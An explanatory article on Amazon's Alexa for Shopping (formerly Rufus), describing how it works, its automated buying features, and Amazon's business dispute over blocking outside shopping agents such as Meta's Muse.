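# Alexa for Shopping and Amazon's strategy on AI shopping agents

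## From Rufus and Alexa to one shopping assistant

Alexa for Shopping is the AI assistant in Amazon's online store. Amazon launched it in the United States on 13 May 2026 and that day retired the name Rufus, which it had used for its shopping chatbot since February 2024. The new assistant combines Rufus's product knowledge with the memory of Alexa+, Amazon's general assistant, so something a customer mentions to a kitchen speaker can affect what the store recommends the next day. Customers can use it through the search bar on Amazon's website and app, and on the Echo Show, Amazon's smart speaker with a screen.

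Amazon wants this assistant to be the main one people use to shop its store. Several AI companies want people to use theirs instead, at Amazon and everywhere else, and retailers have to decide whether to allow it. The two largest in the United States have decided differently. International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) reports that Amazon turned away Muse, a personal agent from Meta, in September 2026, and that a month later Walmart said it would admit outside agents under spending limits that customers set.

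### Shopping agents and agentic commerce

A shopping agent is software that runs on a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) and can both answer questions and act for a shopper, such as by filling a cart or paying. Agentic commerce is buying and selling in which shopping agents do some or all of the searching, choosing and paying.

That definition is wide enough to cover both a shopper who has an agent compare two espresso machines and then presses the buy button personally, and one who tells an agent to buy a pair of headphones, without asking again, once the price drops by 30%. McKinsey estimates, according to International Business Times, that agents could "orchestrate" between $900 billion and $1 trillion of US retail revenue by 2030. The word "orchestrate" leaves unclear how much of that agents would pay for and how much they would only recommend. Americans spent $340.2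 billion online in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1.36 trillion a year at that pace, so the forecast equals roughly two-thirds or more of their current online spending. Present use is far smaller. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain in which AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic.

Much of the argument over Amazon depends on keeping three kinds of tool apart.

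- An advising chatbot answers questions and leaves the buying to the customer. Rufus began this way: people could ask it what to consider in a pair of running shoes, and then they shopped as they always had.
- A store's own agent takes shopping steps inside the store of the company that runs it. Alexa for Shopping belongs here, as does Walmart's assistant, Sparky. Smaller merchants can now get something similar: PYMNTS's *BigCommerce and Firmly Hand Every Merchant a Walmart-Style AI Agent* (2026) describes retailers putting agents on their own websites to keep customers from doing their shopping in somebody else's chatbot.
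- An outside agent comes from a company other than the store it shops in. Muse is one. Another is the assistant inside Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, which can shop on websites at the user's direction. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls the general-purpose ones "horizontal agents", a term that Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, explains as assistants that work across many shops.

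The same software can fall under two of these headings. Alexa for Shopping is the store's own agent on Amazon, but its Buy for Me feature makes it an outside agent on other retailers' websites, where it completes purchases with the customer's stored address and card. Those retailers are then in roughly the position Amazon was in when Muse arrived.

### Alexa, Rufus and Alexa+

For more than a decade, Amazon has wanted people to shop by voice. It released the original Alexa, a voice assistant, with the Echo speaker in November 2014. In a Wall Street Journal report that the blog Pixel Envy quotes, Dana Mattioli compared the plan to Gillette's razor-and-blades model, with Amazon selling the speaker very cheaply and earning the money back on what people bought through it.

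Few people used Alexa to shop. In August 2018 the technology publication The Information reported that people had made a purchase that year with only 2% of the about 50 million Alexa speakers sold, and that 90% of those who tried it did not try again. Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* repeated those numbers and noted that Amazon disputed them but gave none of its own. The exact percentages are uncertain, but other evidence also suggests that voice shopping was rare. In a survey of smart-speaker owners by the consultancy Activate, which Quartz also cites, 38% said they checked the weather, and shopping was not among the reported uses. The Journal later found that people used Alexa in much the same way, for alarms and weather forecasts. "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer," a former senior employee told the paper, in a passage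 that Slashdot reproduces.

Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents seen by the Journal. That business also makes Kindles, Fire TV sticks and video doorbells, so the figure is a poor measure of voice shopping alone. The losses do help explain why the devices division was due to bear the largest share of the roughly 10,000 corporate and technology job cuts Amazon planned in late 2022, as Fortune (2022) noted. Voice shopping probably also failed partly because a speaker with no screen cannot show a shopper six kinds of battery side by side.

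Unlike Alexa, which began on a speaker, Rufus began in Amazon's mobile shopping app. Amazon announced it on 1 February 2024 as a test for a small group of US customers. It drew on Amazon's catalogue, customer reviews, the questions and answers that shoppers post on product pages, and the wider web. It reached all US customers on 12 July 2024, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site.

For its first year or so, Rufus mostly gave advice. By November 2025, according to an Amazon update that month, it could also remember details about a customer's family and habits, put items in the cart for the customer to review, and buy products on other retailers' sites through Buy for Me. Members of Prime, Amazon's paid subscription programme, could also have it buy an item automatically at a price they had chosen. Amazon said more than 250 million customers had used Rufus that year, and later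 raised the count to over 300 million for the whole of 2025. Rufus therefore met the definition of a shopping agent given above about six months before Amazon dropped the name, though people still called it a chatbot.

Alexa+ was Amazon's attempt to rebuild its voice assistant on language models. Amazon unveiled it on 26 February 2025 (Fortune) and ran it for about a year as an early-access programme that tens of millions of people joined. It uses models from Amazon's Nova family and the AI company Anthropic, and it can hold a conversation and book a restaurant table or a ride. In February 2026 Amazon opened it to everyone in the United States. According to Amazon (2026), Prime members get unlimited use at no extra cost, others pay $19.99 a month for the full service, and Alexa.com and the Alexa app offer a free text chat with usage limits.

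By the spring of 2026, Amazon had two assistants that could help a customer shop, and neither had access to what the customer had told the other. Rajiv Mehta, the Amazon vice president in charge of conversational shopping, told GeekWire that customers would start a shopping "mission" in one place and have to start over somewhere else.

### What changed on 13 May 2026

Amazon dropped the Rufus name but kept its functions, including price alerts, cart filling, automatic buying and Buy for Me. Some features that Amazon presented as part of the launch were also slightly older. According to PPC Land's chronology, Rufus got a full year of price history on 1 May, and Amazon announced Scheduled Actions, which let customers automate routine purchases, the same day. The memory that the assistant now shares with Alexa+ was new.

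The other substantial change was where the assistant appears. Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026) explains that users previously had to click a blue and orange icon to call up Rufus. Now a question typed into the main search bar can bring up an AI-written answer by default. The Next Web's *Amazon puts Alexa inside the search bar as agentic commerce heats up* treats this as the structural change in the launch and likens it to Google's placement of AI summaries above its search results. The comparison seems fair, though the idea was not wholly new at Amazon. In the first Rufus test, customers typed questions into the app's search bar, and a chat box then rose from the bottom of the screen. A search now starts a conversation only if the software recognises the query as a question.

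According to Amazon, any US customer with an Amazon account can sign in and use the assistant for free, without a Prime membership, Echo device or the Alexa app. The company planned to make it available to all of them within about a week of the launch. The full Alexa+ does more, but still costs money without Prime. Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* warns that the shopping assistant may redirect customers to Alexa.com or the Alexa app if they ask it to set a timer or turn on the lights. The Echo Show version came in stages, beginning with Alexa+ customers who owned the latest Echo Show 15 or 21.

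Amazon has since widened access. In early November 2026 it began inviting some US customers to shop by text message (Tate, 2026, *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon*). A few days later it brought the assistant to Canada, where it is also free and doesn't require Prime (Blake, 2026, *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada*). In October the company said that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping in the previous twelve months. The assistant had been called that for less than half of that period, so the count includes people who used it as Rufus.

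### What other companies did, September 2025 to November 2026

Amazon's launch fell roughly in the middle of a run of moves by AI companies and other retailers.

- September 2025: OpenAI added a checkout to ChatGPT, starting with purchases from US sellers on Etsy.
- October 2025: Walmart and OpenAI announced a plan to let people buy Walmart goods inside ChatGPT.
- November 2025: Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet's shopping on its site.
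- Early 2026: Walmart announced a partnership with Google to sell through its Gemini assistant, in Wahba's account.
- By May 2026: OpenAI was pulling back its checkout inside ChatGPT, and a court had ordered limits on Comet at Amazon, with an appeal pending, according to Particle News.
- August 2026: Home Depot extended its own assistant, Magic Apron, to all its stores after a limited trial.
- 8 September 2026: Meta released Muse in the United States.
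- 20 September 2026: Amazon blocked Muse, having first asked Meta to remove Amazon from it, as reported by Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.
- 21 October 2026: Walmart opened its site to outside agents with Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026), which introduced profiles, a gateway and terms for them.
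- 21 October 2026: Anthropic unveiled an agent of its own, Claude Duet, a coincidence that The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) picked up.
- November 2026: OpenAI introduced Wallet, which lets agents pay by American Express, Visa or Mastercard within limits that the user sets.
- 25 November 2026: Walmart's Black Friday deals became available through Muse, according to AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026).

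### How Amazon's store earns money

Amazon's store has four main sources of income, and outside agents affect them to different degrees. Amazon buys goods and resells them at a margin. It charges other merchants a commission on each sale they make in its marketplace, plus further fees if they want Amazon to store and deliver their goods. It sells advertising, much of it sponsored listings, which are placements in search results or on product pages that sellers pay for, usually by the click. It also sells Prime, the subscription that bundles free delivery with video, music and, since February 2026, Alexa+.

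If a customer tells an outside agent to buy AA batteries at Amazon, Amazon still earns its margin as the seller or its commission on a marketplace merchant's sale. Its advertising income is less secure. Battery brands pay to appear near the top of the results because people look and click there, but a customer using an agent may never see the page. How the agent treats sponsored listings depends on how its maker designed it. Outside agents could help or hurt Prime. An agent that compares total prices would count a member's free delivery in Amazon's favour, but a customer who no longer opens Amazon's app out of habit has one less reason to keep paying for the membership.

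Amazon controls where advertisements appear in its own assistant. It began charging sellers by the click for sponsored prompts in Rufus on 25 March 2026, seven weeks before the merger. Amazon Ads, the company's advertising arm, now promotes Alexa to brands by arguing that a customer who asks for the best lamp for a child's room has already said what they want, and that Alexa can complete the sale immediately.

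## How Alexa for Shopping works

Suppose a customer types "Breville Barista Express vs Pro", one of Amazon's own example queries, into the main search bar of the Amazon app. The software has to work out what kind of request this is, gather information about the two espresso machines and write an answer. Amazon's engineers described most of these steps when the assistant was still called Rufus. Amazon built Alexa for Shopping on Rufus, so the same general design probably still applies, though the company may have replaced some of the parts.

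### From the search bar to an answer

A customer who types "espresso machine" probably wants a list of espresso machines, while the Breville query calls for a comparison, so the software has to distinguish between them. Amazon explains only that the search bar recognises when someone is asking a question. Its examples suggest that the software infers what the customer wants from the wording, whether or not the query is grammatically a question. "Compare Kindles" is a command, "An E07 error code is flashing on my dishwasher" is a statement, and the Breville query isn't a sentence, yet all three go to the assistant.

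In Rufus, a separate model called the query planner did this kind of sorting. Engineers described it on the *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* blog of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. The planner classified each query and helped find the right information for it, and a second model then wrote the response. According to HKU SPACE's repost of the article, *How Rufus doubled their inference speed and handled Prime Day traffic*, the planner also determined whether each request consisted of keywords or conversational language. Amazon does not mention the planner in its account of the new search bar, so it may use something else there.

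Running two models in sequence adds a delay, because the second can't start writing until the planner has finished. Language models normally produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Amazon sped up the planner with parallel decoding, which drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together. AWS says this technique and Amazon's own AI chips made Rufus's responses twice as fast and halved the cost of running the models. According to an earlier AWS article, customers could start getting a response in less than a second. Speed matters more here than in most chatbots because people expect a search bar to respond almost instantly.

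The assistant then needs facts about the two machines. Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus* describes the method as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant material and then gives it to the language model along with the question. For the Breville query, that material could include both machines' catalogue entries and reviews, as well as web articles. In 2025, Amazon listed The New York Times, USA Today, Good Housekeeping and Vogue among the publications Rufus consulted on products and trends.

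Alexa for Shopping needs the customer's own records to answer some questions. It needs their order history for "When did I last order AA batteries?" and delivery data for "Where is my order?" Other questions depend on something the customer told Alexa on another device.

The Breville customer receives a comparison of the two machines. In the app, customers can also select several products in the search results and have the assistant compare their features, prices and reviews side by side. If they ask a broader question, such as what to consider when buying a surfboard, the assistant can create a custom shopping guide that draws on Amazon and the web. People who type only keywords in the app may also see a short AI-written overview of the product category above their search results. Amazon says customers can click "Why you might like this" on certain product pages for an explanation based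 on their preferences.

Prices are difficult for a language model to get right because they change far more often than the model is retrained. *Rufus*, a study of Amazon's official publications by the search-optimisation firm DEJAN, describes lookups that insert current store data into an answer, including prices, shipping details and whether a deal is still on. The model writes an instruction for what should appear, and Amazon's store systems supply the data. This should prevent most invented prices, but it doesn't prevent bad advice about other things, such as which espresso machine is easier to clean.

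Up to this point, the assistant has only given advice. If the customer chooses the Pro, they can add it to the cart and check out as usual.

### Which models write the answers

Rufus began with a custom language model that Amazon built for shopping. Amazon later moved to a mixture of models on Bedrock, an AWS service that lets developers use models from several companies. Amazon's 2025 description of Rufus lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova, and a custom model based on the store's data. A router chooses among the models in real time based on the type of query and on capability, speed and answer quality.

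Amazon may use a mixture of models partly because shopping questions vary so much in difficulty. "Does this blender crush ice?" may need one line from a product page, while a plan for a home photography studio involves a dozen products that have to work together. Using the most capable model for both would make the easy question slower and more expensive to answer. Engineering convenience also mattered. AWS News' *How Rufus scales conversational shopping experiences to millions of Amazon customers* (2025), a summary of an AWS engineering post, reports that Bedrock let the Rufus team develop new features six times as fast. It also credits Nova's web search feature with reducing defects in the answers.

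Amazon did not name the models behind Alexa for Shopping when it launched the product in May 2026. The list of models it gave in 2025 could easily be out of date, because AI companies often replace their models.

Amazon has also kept much of the design private. DEJAN's list of unpublished items includes the size and architecture of the custom model, the rules the router uses to pick a model, the specifics of the safety measures, and the full set of tests Amazon runs before it releases a change. The most important omission for shoppers and sellers is probably the ranking method, which determines which products and documents the software retrieves first. If the assistant recommends three kettles out of several thousand, nobody outside Amazon can tell how much the choice depended on good reviews, the customer's past purchases, a retailer's payment or chance.

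### One memory for the speaker and the store

Before the merger, Rufus had its own memory, which drew on a customer's shopping activity and what the customer had told it, such as their children's ages or a preference for organic food. If a customer had mentioned a golden retriever that sheds and later asked about a Roomba robot vacuum, Rufus would point out that the Roomba picks up pet hair. In 2025, Amazon planned to add activity from Kindle, Prime Video and Audible within months.

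Alexa for Shopping shares information in both directions between Alexa and Amazon's store. In one example from Amazon, a parent discusses science fair ideas with Alexa on an Echo and settles on a homemade volcano. The next day, the parent asks the assistant in the shopping app for supplies for the project they discussed, without naming it, and the assistant suggests materials for the volcano. In an example of the other direction, a customer sets a price alert in the app on a laptop. A few days later, the Echo announces that the price has dropped, and the customer tells Alexa to buy the item.

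Amazon's dishwasher example shows how shared memory can help customers and how it could go wrong. A customer researches detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher on an Echo Show, and later types that an E07 error code is flashing. Error codes differ between manufacturers, but the assistant has learned from the earlier conversation that the customer owns a Bosch, so it replies that the code points to a drying problem and suggests some fixes. However, someone who had looked up detergent for a parent's Bosch could get troubleshooting tips for the wrong machine.

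Alexa for Shopping's memory is tied to the logged-in profile. According to Amazon, it covers conversations on the company's website and shopping app, Echo devices, Alexa.com, the Alexa app, Fire tablets and Fire TV. Households share several of these, so if a guest chats with the kitchen Echo under the owner's profile, the guest's interests could presumably affect what Amazon recommends to the owner.

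Customers have two ways to see what Amazon has kept about them. They can ask the assistant what it knows about them, then add to or correct details such as family members, pets, interests and dietary needs. They can also review and manage their past conversations, including those about shopping, on a page named Review Alexa History. Amazon's help page does not explain whether deleting a conversation also deletes a preference the software inferred from it.

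The same help page doesn't describe a setting that stops Amazon from using Echo conversations in its store. Amazon advises people not to share information with Alexa that they don't want the company to use, such as sensitive personal data. That advice is easier to follow when typing into a shopping app than in a kitchen, where a person asking Alexa about a medical symptom may not be thinking about shopping.

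### Who decides to pay

The assistant can take shopping actions as well as answer questions. The table lists the main actions by how much the customer delegates to the assistant, from least to most.

| Action | What the software does | Who makes the final decision to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Shows products side by side | The customer, in a separate step |
| Price alert | Watches a price and sends a notification | The customer, after the alert |
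| Adding to the cart | Finds items from past orders or a description and puts them in the cart | The customer, at checkout |
| Scheduled Action | Repeats a task over time, then notifies the customer or fills the cart | The customer, at checkout |
| Buy for Me | Completes the checkout on another retailer's site | The customer, by choosing Buy for Me for that product |
| Auto Buy | Watches a price and places the order when it reaches the target | The software, under an instruction the customer gave earlier |

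Adding items to the cart can require judgement. For "Add my regular dog treats", the assistant only has to check past orders, but for "Reorder everything we used to make pumpkin pie", it has to work out which past purchases went into the pie. Amazon says the assistant will suggest alternatives if something is unavailable. Customers can also photograph a handwritten shopping list and have the assistant add the items to the cart. Mistakes at this stage do little harm as long as the customer reads the cart before paying.

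A Scheduled Action lets the software start work without a new request. Customers can have it restock pet food and paper towels, or find healthy snacks for their children every month. For the snacks, the software has to decide what counts as healthy and what the children might eat. It then adds items to the cart or notifies the customer, without placing the order.

Buy for Me depends on Shop Direct, which shows products that other stores sell but Amazon does not. These products may appear when a customer searches for a brand that Amazon doesn't carry. The customer normally taps through to the other store's website and pays there, but eligible products also have a Buy for Me button. If the customer taps it, Amazon's software goes through the other store's checkout using the customer's stored details. The customer chooses the product and when to buy it, so the software mostly fills in forms.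 Some retailers have complained about the arrangement.

Auto Buy gives the software more control, because it can place an order while the customer is away. The customer gives an instruction such as "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off", and the software checks the price regularly. When the price reaches the target, the software pays with the customer's default payment method. The terms Amazon published for Rufus in 2025 limited the feature to Prime members. Amazon sent the order to their default address, notified them, and gave them 24 hours to cancel for free. A request stayed active for six months unless the customer cancelled it. Amazon's October 2026 guide mentions the default payment method but none of the other terms, so some may have changed.

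Shoppers may forget an instruction over six months. Someone could ask for headphones at 30% off in June, receive a pair as a birthday present in September and find a second pair on the way in November. The 24-hour window helps if they read the notification in time.

Automatic buying lets customers set a target below the current price, and the software buys only if the price falls to that target. Amazon reported in 2025 that customers who used it saved 20% per purchase on average. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly every completed purchase will show a saving and the average leaves out customers whose target price was never reached.

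Auto Buy also requires less judgement from the AI than most of the other actions. The customer has already picked the exact product and the price, so the software only has to compare two numbers and place the order. When the AI has to choose what to buy, it usually just adds items to the cart and leaves the customer to place the order.

### The sunscreen example, step by step

In Amazon's most detailed example of a Scheduled Action, a customer asks the software to "Add this sunscreen to my cart if the price drops to $10", but only if they have not bought it in the past two months. A drop in price triggers the software to check both conditions.

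The first condition is that the sunscreen costs $10. Checking this requires the product's current price on Amazon. The software should treat $10 as a maximum, since a customer who would buy at $10 would surely also buy at $9.50. It also has to match "this sunscreen" to one particular listing, because a travel-size tube at $10 may be no bargain.

The second condition is that the customer has not bought the sunscreen in the past two months. To check this, the software needs the customer's dated order history. Amazon has records of purchases in its own store, but it would not normally know about a tube bought at a pharmacy or one that a spouse ordered from a separate account. The software could therefore add sunscreen to the cart of someone who already has plenty.

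If a customer bought a tube of sunscreen for $14 on 1 June and the price falls to $10 on 10 July, the first condition is met, but two months haven't passed since the last purchase, so the software should do nothing. By 2 August, they have. If the price is still $10, both conditions are met and the software should add the sunscreen to the cart. If the price has gone back up to $14, the customer has to wait for the next sale.

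The August result also depends on when the software checks. If it checked only when the price dropped, it would run on 10 July, find the recent order and stop. Nothing would trigger another check in August, when the customer would want the sunscreen. A daily or weekly check would avoid this problem. Amazon says Scheduled Actions run once or on a recurring schedule, which suggests repeated checks, but it hasn't published how often they happen. Repeated checks create a smaller problem. Both conditions remain true until the customer pays, so the software would keep adding sunscreen unless it also checked whether some was already in the cart.

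The customer still has to review the cart and check out. If they don't look at it for a week, the sale may end before they pay. Auto Buy would solve that, but Amazon's examples of automatic buying set only a price, without a second condition like the one about past purchases.

### What Amazon added between June and November 2026

Amazon kept extending the assistant after the launch. In June it let customers use the assistant to design their own merchandise (Hale, 2026, *Amazon wants to end dodgy knockoffs with its own AI-generated custom merch*). The AI generates artwork, which Amazon prints on clothing or drinkware.

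Rufus gained a full year of price history in May, and by the end of that month it was reaching customers in the United States, Britain, Canada and India, alongside the older 30- and 90-day records, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon's Alexa Offers Customers 365-Day View of Price History* (2026). Customers can tap a link on the product page or ask a question such as whether the item has been on sale in the past month. The longer record helps them judge a discount because, unlike a 90-day record, it can show a customer in November what the same television cost during last year's Black Friday sales.

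In September, Amazon added a way for customers to ask the assistant whether a message, email or phone call really came from the company. Customers describe where it came from, when it arrived and what it said, according to HomePage News' *Amazon Employing ‘Alexa for Shopping’ To Thwart Scammers* (2026). The assistant then checks a catalogue of billions of messages that Amazon's teams have sent. Amazon says about 360,000 people a year had been asking customer service this question. Everything customers submit is also automatically reported to Amazon, which uses the reports against scammers. The feature has to be very reliable, because wrongly confirming that a message is from Amazon could persuade a customer to trust a scammer.

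On 29 October Amazon announced that the assistant could handle more than 100 everyday actions. Sood (2026), in *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more*, describes many of them as chores that people could already do themselves if they found the right menu. Customers can skip a delivery from Subscribe & Save, Amazon's programme for regular orders, or ask about a charge they don't recognise. They can also track a refund, change delivery instructions and manage a wedding registry. Rufus could already track packages and explain how refunds work in 2025, but the assistant now does more of these jobs itself.

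Amazon's October guide also covers "Update Me When", which monitors Amazon and the wider web for news. Customers can ask to be told when an author publishes a new book or an artist announces a tour. A tour alert may never lead to an Amazon purchase, but it gives people another reason to open the app.

On 6 November, Amazon added ordering by text message for a small group of invited US customers. EconoTimes' *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout* (2026) reports that customers accept Amazon's terms and link a phone number, and the assistant then appears in their phone as a contact named "Alexa Shopping". They can send a photo to find similar products, or continue the same conversation in the app or on an Echo. Amazon planned to invite millions more customers within weeks.

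Coglianese (2026) notes in *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa* that the text service can also complete purchases. A single message can cover several jobs. Schock (2026), in *Amazon*, gives the example of dog food, a birthday present and kitchen roll. The dog food is probably the same as last time, but the AI has to choose the present. According to Schock's summary of Amazon's announcement, the assistant reorders a product only after the customer agrees, but it can still buy automatically at a target price. Scammers have an obvious reason to imitate a text thread that can spend money, so the September message check may prove useful.

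The Canadian version, which followed a few days later, can fill carts, buy essential products, provide AI overviews and comparisons, and track prices, according to MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026).

### Errors and testing

Amazon tells customers that the assistant "may not always get things right" and asks them to rate it with a thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings can reveal obvious errors but are much worse at revealing plausible ones, because a customer who buys the second-best espresso machine on the assistant's advice will probably never find out that a better one was available.

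*LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) examined whether AI agents could simulate customers well enough to evaluate a shopping assistant, by comparing the simulations with sessions in which people shopped with Rufus. Participants used Rufus for practical purchases, such as a monitor or a chair for the home, and for ones that depended more on taste, such as an outfit for a summer wedding or a jacket for a group hike. The design suits questions about how people use Rufus and what they think of it, but it would not measure how often Rufus gets a fact wrong. The study also predates the shared memory and the new search bar.

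On the day the text service launched, Schock wrote that nobody had yet independently checked Amazon's description of it, and advised customers to choose their price limits, permissions and stored payment methods deliberately.

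## Amazon's case for its own assistant

Amazon has had to explain why it merged Rufus with Alexa+ and why it keeps other companies' agents from buying in its store. Most of the explanations have come from Andy Jassy, Rajiv Mehta and Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa and Echo. Their arguments support the merger fairly well but are weaker as reasons for keeping out an agent such as Muse.

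### Not having to start over

Mehta's main argument for the merger is that Rufus and Alexa did not share memory. He said in Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* that Amazon wanted customers to be able to continue conversations across devices, so they would repeat fewer searches and questions.

In one of Amazon's examples, a customer asks an Echo to remember that a nephew turns five on 29 July. A couple of weeks before the birthday, the customer opens the shopping app and asks for help with a present. The assistant suggests toys that suit a five-year-old and will arrive on time, without the customer having to repeat the nephew's age or birthday.

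Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent analyst who follows Amazon, also thought the merger made sense. He said in Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent* that Amazon had "two assistants that seemingly can do similar things" and needed only one.

However, the same reasoning would favour allowing outside agents on Amazon. Someone who has spent a week planning a nursery with Muse has to explain it all again to Alexa for Shopping before buying a cot at Amazon. The merger means customers no longer have to repeat themselves between Amazon's own assistants, but people who prefer another company's assistant still do, because Amazon blocks outside agents.

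### What Amazon already knows about its customers

Jassy argues that a store's own agent can serve customers better because the store already has their records. At a conference held by the news outlet Semafor on 17 November 2026, he said a customer should be able to ask an app for the deodorant they always use, and the app can buy it because it has their past orders, address and payment details. *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026), a full account of his remarks by the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that Amazon's shopping tools also draw on a profile of each customer called "About You".

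In February 2026 Jassy argued more broadly that shoppers want wide selection, low prices, fast delivery and a retailer they can trust. According to Retail Brew (2026), he conceded that horizontal agents are "pretty good at aggregating selection", but said retailers are much better at providing all four.

Rausch said Amazon's approach is more reliable than competing AI shopping tools because the company controls the core shopping infrastructure, according to ChatAI's *Amazon Is Turning Alexa Into an AI Shopping Agent*. Amazon's assistant can look up a price in the systems that will charge the customer, while an outside agent may have to read it from a web page that could be outdated.

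Accountability may also favor Amazon's own assistant. Carlucci, a commentator quoted in Customer Experience Dive, thinks people trust a retailer's own agent partly because the retailer is directly accountable for the service.

Deodorant is a favourable example for Amazon because the customer has already chosen the product and probably bought it there before. Order history helps much less when someone is buying their first pushchair, and that customer may care more about seeing what other stores charge. GeekWire describes the launch as a bet that customers will value a personalised experience more than being able to compare products across retailers.

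The stored address and card are a weaker advantage than the order history. Buy for Me uses a customer's address and card to pay at stores where the customer may never have shopped, so an outside agent could presumably do the same at Amazon. The order history is harder to replace, but it covers only what people bought from Amazon. An agent with access to a customer's email could find receipts from many stores.

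### Alexa outside the store

People often notice that they need something well before they open a shopping app. Amazon says Alexa+ is available on hundreds of millions of devices. A customer who runs out of olive oil while cooking can tell the Echo immediately, and Amazon then has a good chance of making the sale before another store can compete for it. *Amazon debuts text-to-shop AI agent feature* (James, 2026) reported in November that customers can also order by text, which gives Amazon a similar opportunity with people who have only a phone to hand.

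The argument about the Alexa name comes mainly from Kaziukėnas, who told Modern Retail that Alexa was a much stronger brand than Rufus and that the change would probably lead more people to use the assistant. Jassy's 2026 letter to shareholders, about 5,000 words long, mentioned Alexa six times and Rufus not at all. Familiarity could also be a disadvantage, since many Echo owners know Alexa mainly as a way to set timers.

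Amazon has told Modern Retail that customers make three times more purchases with Alexa+ devices than with the original Alexa. That increase is probably from a very low base, and early users of Alexa+ may also have been keener on voice assistants than most people.

These devices give Amazon a reason to put its assistant in as many places as possible. But customers who already have another agent on their phone can mention the olive oil to that agent just as easily, so the devices give them little reason to use Amazon's.

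### Jassy on outside agents

Jassy's main criticism of outside agents is that they do not work well enough yet. On Amazon's earnings call on 29 October 2026, he said few customers were doing much shopping through them because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient" than going directly to a retailer. Constantin reports that Jassy expected Amazon to work with horizontal agents but believed Alexa for Shopping would be "the primary shopping agent customers use to shop Amazon".

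Jassy had been saying much the same for a year. In October 2025 he told analysts that most outside agents lacked personalisation and often got prices and delivery estimates wrong. Modern Retail (2025) still took his remarks as apparently the first clear sign that Amazon was open to working with outside agents. At Davos in January 2026, he told the journalist Jessica Lessin that he expected the experience to improve (*My Interview With Andy Jassy*). In February he complained again about wrong prices and product details, and said that horizontal agents "don't have any of your shopping history".

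Some evidence from the agents' makers supports him. According to Modern Retail (2026), OpenAI dropped its Shopping Research tool, launched only the previous November, because it was too slow. A customer who can reorder batteries with one tap has little reason to wait several minutes for an agent to do it.

But some of the faults Jassy described in October result from Amazon's own policy, and Amazon could help fix them. In 2025 it took steps to stop several companies' software, including Google's, Meta's and Perplexity's, from collecting information from its site. An agent that cannot read Amazon's current prices will get more of them wrong. Since September 2026, customers who send Muse to Amazon have also met a block, which makes using Muse less convenient than shopping on the site themselves.

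At the Semafor conference in November, Jassy said Amazon had never ruled out admitting outside agents. He set two conditions. Customers must have a good experience, which he said the agents did not yet provide, and there must be a "fair exchange of value" (English wording from Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). According to IT之家, he also said Amazon was talking to each of the companies involved.

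AI companies could meet the condition about customer experience largely by improving their agents, especially if Amazon gave them better data, but a fair exchange of value requires Amazon's agreement. Jassy has used versions of that phrase since October 2025. It could mean a fee, a promise to show sponsored listings, access to what the agent knows about the customer, or something else. Amazon could still shut out a very good agent because it and the agent's developer disagreed about money.

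### Permission and the delivery-app comparison

Amazon also has an argument that would apply even if outside agents worked perfectly. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said in September 2026 that outside applications that offer to make purchases for people should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions" about whether to take part (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon had used nearly the same words about outside shopping agents in its dispute with Perplexity in November 2025.

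Amazon demands that an agent identify itself, so that the store knows software is doing the shopping and which company runs it. It also demands that the agent stay away if the store does not want it. Amazon's specific complaints about Muse, such as its alleged failure to identify itself while browsing, are based largely on the first demand.

Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps and to online travel agencies that sell airline tickets. A delivery app can cause trouble for a restaurant even when it brings in business. If the app shows last month's menu, the kitchen gets orders for dishes it no longer makes, and the customer may blame the restaurant. A restaurant that has agreed to take part can correct the menu and plan for the extra orders.

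Jassy said at the Semafor conference that every retailer should have the right to decide how it deals with AI agents. Amazon says it applies its policies equally to all outside agents. Some users of two other agents, Instinct and OpenAI's Dots, have reported trouble shopping on Amazon.

Home Depot's chief information officer has said that its online store is willing to accept agents but wants them to identify themselves before they start shopping, IT之家 reports. That would let a store know who is placing an order without banning agents, and customers would still be free to choose their own.

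### Reasons others attribute to Amazon

Amazon publicly argues for its own assistant on grounds of convenience, accuracy, trust and permission. Outside observers and unnamed sources have suggested that the company's commercial interests matter at least as much.

Herrera reports that Amazon and Meta have held several rounds of talks about connecting Muse to the store, and that search results and advertising are two major issues. People familiar with the talks said Amazon was worried about losing advertising revenue and about the quality of the products Muse would show. They also said executives feared that shopping agents would weaken the company's relationship with its customers. Both companies declined to comment. The worry about quality matches what Jassy says in public, but Amazon has not presented either of the other two reported concerns as its reason for the block.

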